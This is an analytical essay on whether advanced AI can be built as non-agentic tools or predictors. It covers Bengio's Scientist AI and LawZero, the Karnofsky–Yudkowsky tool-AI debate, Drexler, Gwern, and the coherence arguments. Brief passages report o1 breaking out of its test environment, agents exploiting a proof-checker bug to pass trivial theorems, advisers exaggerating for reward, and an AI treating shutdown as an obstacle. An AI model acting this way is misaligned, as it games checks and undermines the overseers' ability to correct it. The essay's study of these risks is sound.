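They are especially concerned about confident mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.1, they count it as a failure when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95 per cent although the posterior is below 90, or a probability below 5 per cent although the posterior is above 10. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions people will ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. Whether training on real hardware gets close enough is an empirical question. The result also allows serious mistakes on rare questions, some of which may be important, such as a question about a new disease.

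One philosophical objection is that sorting sources into facts and claims requires taking a side on whether moral statements can be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong", whether or not they agree with the statement. This keeps the moral dispute out of the data, but the accuracy argument covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor would find moral truths even if there are any.

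Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data would be communication acts. The Predictor might then learn what "the drug works" means in medicine, where trials test such claims, but have no sound basis for judging a claim about someone's motives. Bengio and colleagues respond in part by requiring the Explainer to always consider whether a claim is true. They also expect the meaning of factual statements to carry over from one field to another, as it does in ordinary language. They call this expectation a premise that needs testing, and suggest checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations of a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

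The most practical objection is that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible for problems of this size and that real data are limited and sometimes biased. Bengio and colleagues reply that their guarantees apply when there is enough data and computation, and that the scaffold can leave a margin for error. If the Predictor were known to be within 5 percentage points of the posterior, an answer of 30 per cent would mean the posterior lies between 25 and 35 per cent. They leave measuring the error to future work, and without that measurement nobody can set the margin properly.

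In mathematics, the gap between the ideal posterior and a network's estimate can be large. The ideal posterior assigns a probability of 1 to every statement that follows from the axioms, but a network that cannot find the proof has to assign a lower one. The definition of the ideal posterior does not specify how much computation it would take to close that gap.

Even a perfect calculation can give the wrong answer if the data are slanted. Suppose the maker in the earlier example had run ten trials and published only one that came out positive. With a useless drug, the chance of at least one positive result in ten is about 40 per cent, and with a working drug it is nearly 100. The published trial would raise the probability that the drug works from 27 per cent to only about 48, instead of 86. The mathematics in the 2026 paper can handle such cases because it models which facts enter the data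 as well as the facts themselves. The Predictor would still have to learn how drug makers choose what to publish. Bengio and colleagues also exclude data that someone has selected to steer the system.

### What LawZero has built by December 2026

Much of the system exists only as requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do but provide no finished algorithm for it. This gap is serious because the Predictor treats every observation as certain. If the program recorded the press release as the fact "the drug works", the Predictor would assign that claim a probability of 100 per cent, and no number of failed trials could lower it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and propose handling them with data checks and more cautious answers.

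They also argue that the Predictor need not be less capable than a language model. The rewritten records keep all the information in the original text, so a Predictor that learned them well could in principle recover the probability of each next word. They have not tested this. Even if the Predictor could match today's language models, that would not show that it could become superintelligent.

A superintelligent assistant would probably need to search for information and run experiments. Bengio and colleagues would put this activity in the scaffold, where people could read the code, but they do not design an agentic scaffold or argue that one would be safe. They also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact. Their paper does contain a safety theorem. Under certain assumptions, it limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and unlike the accuracy guarantees,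 it applies at every step of training.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build the system. It describes its aim as non-agentic AI that could speed up science, oversee AI agents and improve the understanding of AI risks. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its starting donations at $40 million, while The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* gives US$30 million. The two figures are about equal if the first is in Canadian dollars. The Logic's article also reports a later grant from the Gates Foundation.

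In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million to it.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it lists tests of the rewriting step and of the Predictor's caution as future work. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented LawZero's formal safety case as support for a system that would watch and block other models, but that case is a proof about a design and doesn't measure how a working system behaves. In November 2026 Be Giant still described the honest AI as a system researchers were building.

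In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail in the short term and to train a Scientist AI from scratch in the long term. The 2026 design keeps only the long-term plan and does not start from a language model. However, they suggest fine-tuning a language model on rewritten data with the new objective, as a cheaper experiment to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. The result would be indirect evidence at best, because the model would start with a tendency to imitate that training from scratch should avoid.

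## The view that superintelligence can be built as tools, and the pressure to build agents

LawZero's plan depends on training a new kind of model. An older proposal would require much less change from developers, who would keep building software as they mostly do already, with a program working out an answer and a person deciding what to do about it. Whether that could produce a superintelligence depends partly on engineering. It also depends on markets, because a company that sells advice may lose customers to one whose program does the whole job.

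### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superintelligent agents. His argument, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

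Karnofsky describes a tool as software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and suspected that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking any. If so, developers could leave out the instruction to act without making the system less intelligent.

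He anticipated some objections. If a tool needed more data, he wrote, it could list what to collect and why, and people could approve the list. A tool could also go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement to produce a better tool. He also addressed the worry that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory as well, so the remedy was security against people who launch unsafe agents. His reply implies that, without enforcement, tools would not remain the only kind of advanced AI.

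Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought that both steps hid most of the difficulty. Google Maps searches a road network that is already mapped, but there is no such map for curing a disease. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) gives the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid them would have to invent and run algorithms, so its first step would be to carry out a research programme rather than score a list of options.

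The second step is hard because a full explanation can be useless. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The tool therefore needs some criterion for selecting what to tell the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program that chooses its reports for their results can therefore do harm even if it can affect the world only through a reader.

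Whether an adviser gains by exaggerating depends on how training scores it. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to a client who followed it, but a plain description persuades only three clients in ten. If training scores the adviser on results, it gets 3 on average with the plain description and could get 9 by exaggerating until nine in ten agreed. If training scores it on what the plan would be worth if the client followed it, it gets 10 however it describes the plan, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler recommends the second method, but warns that competition may still favor advisers whose messages people like.

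An honest plan could also lead the owner to turn a tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and one of those resources is the AI itself. If the owner asks how to win a market, a good AI planner might correctly recommend being put in charge of the company. It needs no ambition to reach that conclusion, and the owner would have a good reason to follow the advice.

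### Drexler's services

Drexler applied the tool idea to a whole industry instead of a single program. He expects general intelligence to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, and some of which develop new services. People could then get superhuman help with nearly any task without any single system pursuing its own goal across all of them.

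Drexler's leading example is translation. A translator takes in one text and produces another, and then the task is over. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, law and psychology to choose the right words, but training that rewarded quality and economy would focus all that knowledge on the text. Drexler argues that the usual reasons to seek resources or avoid shutdown come from goals with no definite limit in scope or time, which great knowledge does not by itself supply.

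The services could still improve rapidly. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and learning rules. Drexler expected developers to automate one research task after another in this way, until AI did most of the work of improving AI. The improvement would happen during development, while the finished products stayed fixed long enough for people to test them. A self-driving car, for instance, need not redesign itself on the road, because a central laboratory can pool the whole fleet's experience, improve the software and send out an update.

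Drexler treats agents as one class of product among others. He argues that a general, self-modifying agent would offer little that the services did not, so the incentive to build one would be "remarkably small". Language models have weakened this prediction. One model can translate, write code and give medical information, so a general system no longer looks harder to build than a large set of specialised ones. A company that has such a system can turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold and some further training.

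A collection of bounded services might also behave like an agent. Suppose a company connects separate services for forecasting sales, planning campaigns, buying advertising and measuring the results, and lets them run in a loop. Each service has a narrow task, but together they steer towards higher sales. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises this possibility, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding it need further study.

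### Simulators and the intelligence forklift

Neither Karnofsky nor Drexler had described a system like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, yet it could produce characters who made plans and argued for them. The simulator view, proposed in 2022, explains this by distinguishing the model from the characters it portrays.

Given the opening of a detective story, such a model can write a detective who sets traps and a thief who avoids them. It can continue the story from either side, and it writes the thief's arrest if the plot calls for it. The characters have opposing goals, but there is no sign that the model favors either. Supporters of the view compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person running for a bus but do not share the person's goal of catching it.

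On this view, a predictor can portray agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. Characters can vanish when the scene changes, and training gives the model no incentive to preserve them, because its own outputs never influenced the text it learned from. This supports Karnofsky's claim that ability and aims can be separated. It is less reassuring about how people might use the model, since a program that carries out a simulated detective's instructions and feeds back the results creates a system that acts as a detective. The view also describes models best before developers train them further to play one character, such as a helpful assistant, nearly all the time.

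The forklift argument, from 2023, is that any agent that relies on a language model, human or artificial, gets most of its intelligence from a predictor that has no goals. A weightlifter can lift far more than an ordinary person, but an ordinary person with a forklift can lift more than the weightlifter. The strength belongs to the person and the machine together, and many people can use the same machine. A language model would be a forklift for thinking.

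This argument depends on the premise that intelligence grows with the computation that goes into a model. If that is true, and developers spend 99.9 per cent of the computation on predicting text, then nearly all the intelligence must come from text prediction. According to the argument, training by trial and action could not replace it as the main source, because a model that has to act and wait for a result cannot make trillions of small adjustments.

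### How much of training is still prediction

The premise suited the models of its time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased the computation for text prediction about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times more, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

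SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, says OpenAI used the same underlying predictor, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models. If so, the improvements over those 18 months came entirely from later training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

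Neither fact gives the share of computation, and the research institute Epoch AI describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. The most direct evidence comes from small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best way to divide a fixed budget between prediction and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent in a model with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to about 28 per cent in one with 680 million. The leading models are hundreds of times larger, so the trend may not hold for them, but even 20 per cent is 200 times the share assumed in the forklift argument.

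At least one developer, the coding company Cursor, seems to have gone further. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on training the underlying predictor. The blog extends this to frontier laboratories generally, but a single coding model is not enough evidence for that.

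Counting arithmetic operations also understates how much of the hardware time goes to reinforcement learning. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that developers use 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's capacity when training a predictor, but only 5 to 20 per cent during reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice the hardware time for the same arithmetic, so a 28 per cent share of the operations would take about 44 per cent of the hardware time.

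The figure of 99.9 per cent is therefore out of date, but computation was never a precise measure of where ability comes from. Prediction corrects a model at every word, whereas reinforcement learning may give it a single score after thousands of words. So reinforcement learning that uses a fifth of the computation could teach far less than a fifth of what the model knows, yet account for most of its ability to solve hard problems. The Go program AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. The forklift argument still holds for knowledge, most of which still seems to come from prediction, but it is much weaker for the skill of using that knowledge.

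More reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a system more agentic. Drexler points out that this training uses reward to adjust a system, that the finished system need not seek reward, and that the task can be as bounded as proving one theorem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that training for effectiveness tends to make AIs more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. The incident shows that o1 took initiative to complete a task, but not that it had a goal beyond the task.

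### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argues that tools will lose to agents even if tools are possible and safe. The economic half of the argument starts from customers' preference for results over advice. A driver would rather arrive without driving than have excellent directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is valuable for a few microseconds.

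Requiring people to approve each step also slows the work down. Suppose a program spends an hour on an analysis and a person spends an hour checking it. If the program becomes ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes instead of 120, and the person's check takes up 91 per cent of that time. The job will never take less than an hour, however fast the program gets. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. As the AI gets faster, the human check makes up more of the remaining delay, so removing it speeds up the job by a larger factor.

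The human check may stop being worth the delay in any case. Gwern recounts the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A human check is worth more where the machine could be pursuing the wrong objective, because more skill does not correct that.

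The other half of Gwern's argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within about one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees above which a material fails. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand trials. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, because each result halves the range and $2^{10}=1{,}024$. In general, for an error of $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the range, choosing the tests this way reduces their number from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

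Gwern finds similar gains at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. Training can choose the most informative examples, and another program can choose the network's design. At the outermost level, a system can choose its own experiments and reach situations that are not in any human record. An agent can also do anything a tool does, by giving answers and taking no other action, so Gwern concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

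That last step is sound for ideal systems, but it leaves open that tools could do as well as agents, and Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train. The evidence that agents do better depends on a very broad idea of action. When a network gives more weight to one word than another, it makes a choice in Gwern's sense, but it doesn't select an action for its expected effect on the world. The engineer's procedure of halving the range is a few lines of code. Bengio and colleagues' rule for Scientist AI likewise lets a component learn which databases to search if it is rewarded for more accurate prediction. So most of Gwern's examples show that intelligence benefits from selecting data and computation well, which a designer can provide without giving the system aims in the world.

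Experiments are harder to fit into a tool. Karnofsky's answer was that the tool would propose experiments and people would approve them. This keeps the benefit of well-chosen experiments but reintroduces the delay of waiting for people. The delay matters little when the experiment itself is slow. If a drug trial lasts two years and a committee takes a week to approve it, removing the committee saves less than 1 per cent of the total time. But if a program can run a thousand software experiments in an hour, approving them one by one would take up nearly all the time.

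### How agentic the leading systems are in late 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Genewein and colleagues, who share it, list several achievements from 2026 that required AI to do far more than give a single answer. AI translated Bun, a widely used programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks. OpenAI's system found, tested and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user control of a computer.

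The mathematical results are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups. They also list an OpenAI proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. They describe these as products of AI runs, which doesn't show how far each depended on a model planning its own work.

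A long run can still produce the kind of output a tool would. Someone asks for a proof and gets a proof, and the drafted Linux repairs change nothing until someone installs them. From the outside, the system calculates and then reports, as Karnofsky described. During the run, however, it chooses what to try next based on what it expects to find, and people check the result instead of approving each step.

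That arrangement works best where checking is easy, as when a program can verify a proof line by line, but even then it can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of agents worked on mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Someone who looked only at the number of accepted theorems would have missed all of this.

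The case for letting AI work without human approval at each step is strongest in AI research itself. The DeepMind report cites an estimate that keeping up the long-run rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with an AI system capable of doing research could run 20 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers from other work. If a person had to approve each copy's next step, the company would also have to find 20 times as many supervisors.

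Non-agentic systems keep an advantage where the question has a fixed form and there are many recorded answers to learn from. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that laboratories had already measured. Machine-learning weather models learned from decades of observations, and their forecasts do not alter the weather. An agent that needs to know a protein's shape would do better to run AlphaFold than to work it out by planning. Services of the kind Drexler described exist, but agents are now among their users.

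### Agreeing to build only tools

If agents are more profitable than tools, relying on tools would require people to refrain from building agents. Gwern takes this as a reason to expect the tool approach to fail. But Steven Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that someone could gain an advantage by removing the restrictions from any design, however safe, so people will eventually have to agree on a stopping point. He suggests that oracles might be the easiest place to stop.

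Byrnes gives two reasons to prefer an oracle to a cautious agent. A rogue employee could make a cautious agent dangerous by deleting the code that makes it ask permission. Making an oracle dangerous would take more work, though Byrnes is unsure how much. A rule that advanced AI may only display output on a screen would also be easier to state and check than a rule about how cautious an agent must be, which people could argue over endlessly. If an oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one.

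Byrnes offered the argument with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The argument also assumes that someone has already worked out how to make an oracle honest. One commenter doubted that companies would respect the limit, since a company that had gained from each upgrade would insist that the next one was still narrow AI. By late 2026 the laboratories had passed Byrnes's stopping point, because their systems routinely run code and use other software. An agreement would now require withdrawing products that people already use, which is harder than banning something nobody has built.

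Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls tool AI. For example, a self-driving car could be autonomous because it is narrow, and a general scientific assistant could be highly intelligent if it did not act by itself. He would enforce this by limiting the computing power used to train and run AI, and by increasing legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

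This approach accepts the economic half of Gwern's argument and tries to change the incentives. An agent that saves a company a supervisor's salary is less attractive if the company must pay for any damage it causes. The limits on computing power are less precise. They can keep every system below a certain size, but they apply equally to a general assistant that waits for instructions and to the same model inside a scaffold that lets it act. The scaffold is a small program that may require almost no extra training computation. For models below the limit, enforcing the distinction between tools and agents would depend on liability law and on inspectors who can see how people use the models.

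## The view that intelligence is the power to steer outcomes

Proposals to allow tools and restrict agents assume that a system can be extremely capable without pursuing goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), think this stops being true once tasks become hard enough. They see intelligence largely as the power to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely, and they expect any system with a lot of this power to behave as though it wants those outcomes.

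### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure that power. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the system's preferences. Optimisation power then depends on the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\frac{|\{x'\in\Omega : x'\succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

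Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes, $x$ is the one achieved, and $x'\succeq x$ means that $x'$ ranks at least as high as $x$. The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

Suppose a system prefers as many heads as possible among ten coins. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements is all heads, so a system that achieves it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it manages nine heads, eleven arrangements are at least as good, and the figure falls to about 6.5 bits. Five heads, the most likely result of tossing the coins, gives only 0.7 bits.

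The measure depends on how the system ranks outcomes. Any arrangement of heads and tails would also count as 10 bits for a system that preferred exactly that arrangement. Yudkowsky responds by attributing preferences to something only if doing so shortens the overall description of what it does. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always lands heads. Describing a system by its goals becomes useful when an observer can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there, as when a strong chess program plays a beginner.

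Commenters pointed out that the measure ignores effort. A program that tries all 1,024 combinations of a lock gets the same 10 bits as a locksmith who opens it at once. Another commenter asked how intelligence differs from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in one field. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes into account the resources a system uses and the range of problems it can handle.

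Like the Legg-Hutter measure, this one scores results. The outcomes it ranks can be strings of symbols rather than events in the wider world. If the ranking puts valid proofs first, a program that prints a valid proof scores very highly, whether or not it has preferences about what happens to the proof. The measure therefore does not establish that powerful optimisers are agents. Soares relies on an argument about long tasks to support that claim.

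### Soares's argument from long tasks

In November 2023, Soares argued that language models' apparent lack of wants was nearly the same fact as their poor performance on long tasks, such as large engineering projects. He was responding to people who thought language models had undermined the older fears about agents, because the models were impressive yet did not seem to want anything.

He reasons that long tasks in the real world involve surprises. A system that drifted towards a different target after each setback would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds reliably must keep turning back towards the same target. In a project of fifty steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of a setback, a system that follows a fixed plan and gives up at the first setback finishes about 8 per cent of the time. If it can get round nine setbacks in ten, it finishes about 78 per cent of the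 time.

Nobody can avoid this by writing a complete plan in advance. A research project with twenty experiments, each with three possible results, could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways, and a surprising result may force the researchers to rethink the theory behind the remaining experiments. Soares had argued earlier that an oracle asked for such a plan would either fail, recommend running a capable reasoner on the spot, or ask for observations and give one instruction at a time. In the last two cases, the reasoner or the instructions would raise much the same worries as an agent.

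Soares calls this persistent return to a target "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The definition does not depend on whether the system has feelings. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, in which a blender spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry for apples and plugs itself in. An observer would have good reason to say the blender had a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

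He adds, with less argument, that an AI's target may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good food, company and admiration, and they invented contraception. An AI that had learned to overcome obstacles in pursuit of the wrong target would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. Whether training produces such unintended goals is a separate question from whether long tasks require goals.

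### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He argued that skill at working out which actions lead to a result is different from wanting that result. If a system can identify which action would produce the most of X, someone can also ask it which action would produce the most of Y. A system that wanted X would have a reason to slant its answer about Y, while one that only understood causes and effects would help equally well with either.

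The distinction also applies to long tasks, because a scaffold can prompt a language model for one step at a time and report each result back to it. The model's suggestions will then take account of each new obstacle, as Soares requires, even if the model is indifferent to whether the project succeeds.

Defenders of Soares answered that the model and its scaffold together keep returning to a target, so the combined system wants the outcome even if the model does not. Christiano accepted that one could define wanting this way, but objected that people could then change what the system wants by typing a different prompt. He said the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people not being able to control or test what an AI wants, and he called the step from this kind of wanting to the kind those arguments require a "sleight of hand". One defender agreed that controllable wants would be much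 safer, but said that whether an AI wants something is a separate question from whether people can control what it wants.

Another commenter compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's work but whose manager cares about the whole year. Developers could train a model for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour's actions, without ever rewarding the final outcome. The commenter conceded that this would be less reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of imitation and human engineering. That concession matters more now than in 2023, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning.

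Christiano did expect that systems would be more likely to want things as they became more powerful. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations would probably come to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He traced the danger to how developers train a system, so a different kind of training might produce the ability to do long tasks without that danger. Soares's account leaves much less room for this, because it treats the ability and the wanting as two descriptions of the same behaviour.

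The chess example shows a weakness in Soares's definition. He treats a chess program as wanting to win in a limited sense, because it steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. One commenter pointed out that the program does nothing if someone tips over the board. If it counts as wanting to win, wanting can be harmless, and if it doesn't, a system can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything. Soares can reply that a chess program faces only the obstacles the rules allow, whereas an engineering project can run into almost anything. The danger would then come from the range of obstacles a system can deal with, including people who try to stop it, rather than from how far ahead it plans.

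Christiano also asked for a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. A commenter passed on an example Soares had given elsewhere, which was to train a model only on writing from before 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it invents the indirect answers that later thinkers reached, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. This tests for original thought more than for wanting, so success would not settle the dispute. Another participant gave 85 per cent odds that, if AI could soon write novels as good as those in a typical bookshop, a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He admitted he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way both sides would accept.

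### Prediction and steering in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the view in the chapter "Learning to Want" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter's thesis, according to *Resources for Chapter 3* on the book's website, is that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. "Want" again means to reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles and adapting to change.

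The site's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction has an objective standard. A forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened does best on average by reporting the probabilities it believes. Two excellent predictors with the same information will therefore tend to agree. Steering has no such standard, because two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. More computing power and data will not correct a mistaken goal, though they may automatically correct a mistaken prediction.

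Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish prediction from steering, but they argue that predicting well itself takes steering, which is an objection to the idea of building a system that only predicts. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change course. They think that even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. Defenders of non-agentic systems disagree with them about whether running experiments or choosing what to think about requires goals in the outside world.

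Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect developers to keep AI passive. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* compares the ideal tool to a screwdriver, which stops turning screws when someone puts it down. Some AIs have been lazy, and the companies retrained them to push harder. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to keep doing this because tasks such as finding cures require initiative. Their prediction is about what companies will do, and it would hold even if a passive superintelligence were possible.

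In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects the chapter's way of talking, arguing that a computer follows simple instructions and has no desires, however complicated the results. He says that if an AI seems to pursue goals, this is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of this, since their definition concerns only behaviour and a system trained to steer outcomes still meets it. Fortnow's objection has more force against the later chapters, which he reads as giving AI preferences and self-interest of its own. Showing that a trained habit of finishing tasks leads to an interest in survival requires further argument.

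### The coherence argument

A mathematical argument supports the idea that competent systems must pursue something consistently. It rests on the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns choices between gambles. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete (it can rank any two gambles, possibly as equal), transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), continuous (small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference) and independent (mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change their order). Then some utility function $u$ exists such that

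$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where gamble $L$ gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ and gamble $M$ gives it with probability $q_i$. The agent behaves as though it gives every outcome a number and picks the gamble with the highest average.

According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks these conditions also exposes itself to guaranteed losses. Suppose a sailor prefers Lisbon to Cádiz, Cádiz to Tangier and Tangier to Lisbon. He pays €1 to exchange his Lisbon ticket for one to Tangier, €1 to exchange that for one to Cádiz, and €1 to exchange that for one to Lisbon, which leaves him with the ticket he started with and €3 less. A capable agent would presumably stop making such mistakes, so it would come to act as if it maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more modest lesson on their site, since no finite mind is perfectly efficient.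 They argue that insofar as a mind does any difficult task very well, it is doing something like holding beliefs and something like satisfying preferences, though it may not have separate parts for the two.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. A similar function exists for a rock or a predictor. The fact that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility therefore implies nothing about whether it will seek resources or resist shutdown, unless something limits which utility functions are allowed.

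The best reply is to set such a limit, and Yudkowsky's own rule about description length suggests one. The function for the twitching robot is no shorter than a list of its twitches, so crediting the robot with a goal adds nothing. A robot that tried to twitch as many times as possible before it broke would be different, because its goal is short to state and would predict that the robot avoids damage. The worrying claim is then that a simple goal about the world will explain the behaviour of capable AI well. This may be true, since people pay for AI that produces results in the world, but that reason depends on customers and training, and the claim does not follow from the theorem.

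In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. His main target is completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. A sailor might be unable to rank Lisbon against Cádiz, even after someone adds €10 to the Lisbon ticket. He is not indifferent, because then the €10 would make him prefer Lisbon. He might exchange Lisbon plus €10 for Cádiz, and later exchange Cádiz for Lisbon without the money, which would leave him €10 worse off. He can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. After giving up Lisbon plus €10, he would refuse plain Lisbon and keep Cádiz, avoiding the loss without ranking the two cities.

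John Wentworth and David Lorell replied later that year that agents with such gaps often have a reason to fill them. For example, Ann and Ben might own a shipping firm that acts only when both agree. One of two equally likely deals will come up. The first would be worth 3 to Ann and −1 to Ben, and the second −1 to Ann and 3 to Ben. If they wait, one of them will veto whichever deal appears. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each expects $0.5\times3+0.5\times(-1)=1$. The firm then behaves as though it had a single utility function, the sum of theirs. Gaps can therefore make agents worse off, but only agents that foresee such bargains and can bind themselves to them. Thornley has since suggested that designers might use gaps to build agents that do not care when people shut them down.

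Even if the coherence argument is sound, it does not settle whether intelligence requires agency. The theorem assumes an entity that already prefers some outcomes to others and shows what form its preferences should take. A predictor with well-calibrated probabilities and no preferences would not be worse off for violating the theorem's conditions, because it does not prefer any outcome to another.

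### Whether the view is true by definition

If intelligence means the power to steer outcomes, then intelligence without steering is a contradiction in terms. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg's exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo shows how much can depend on a definition.

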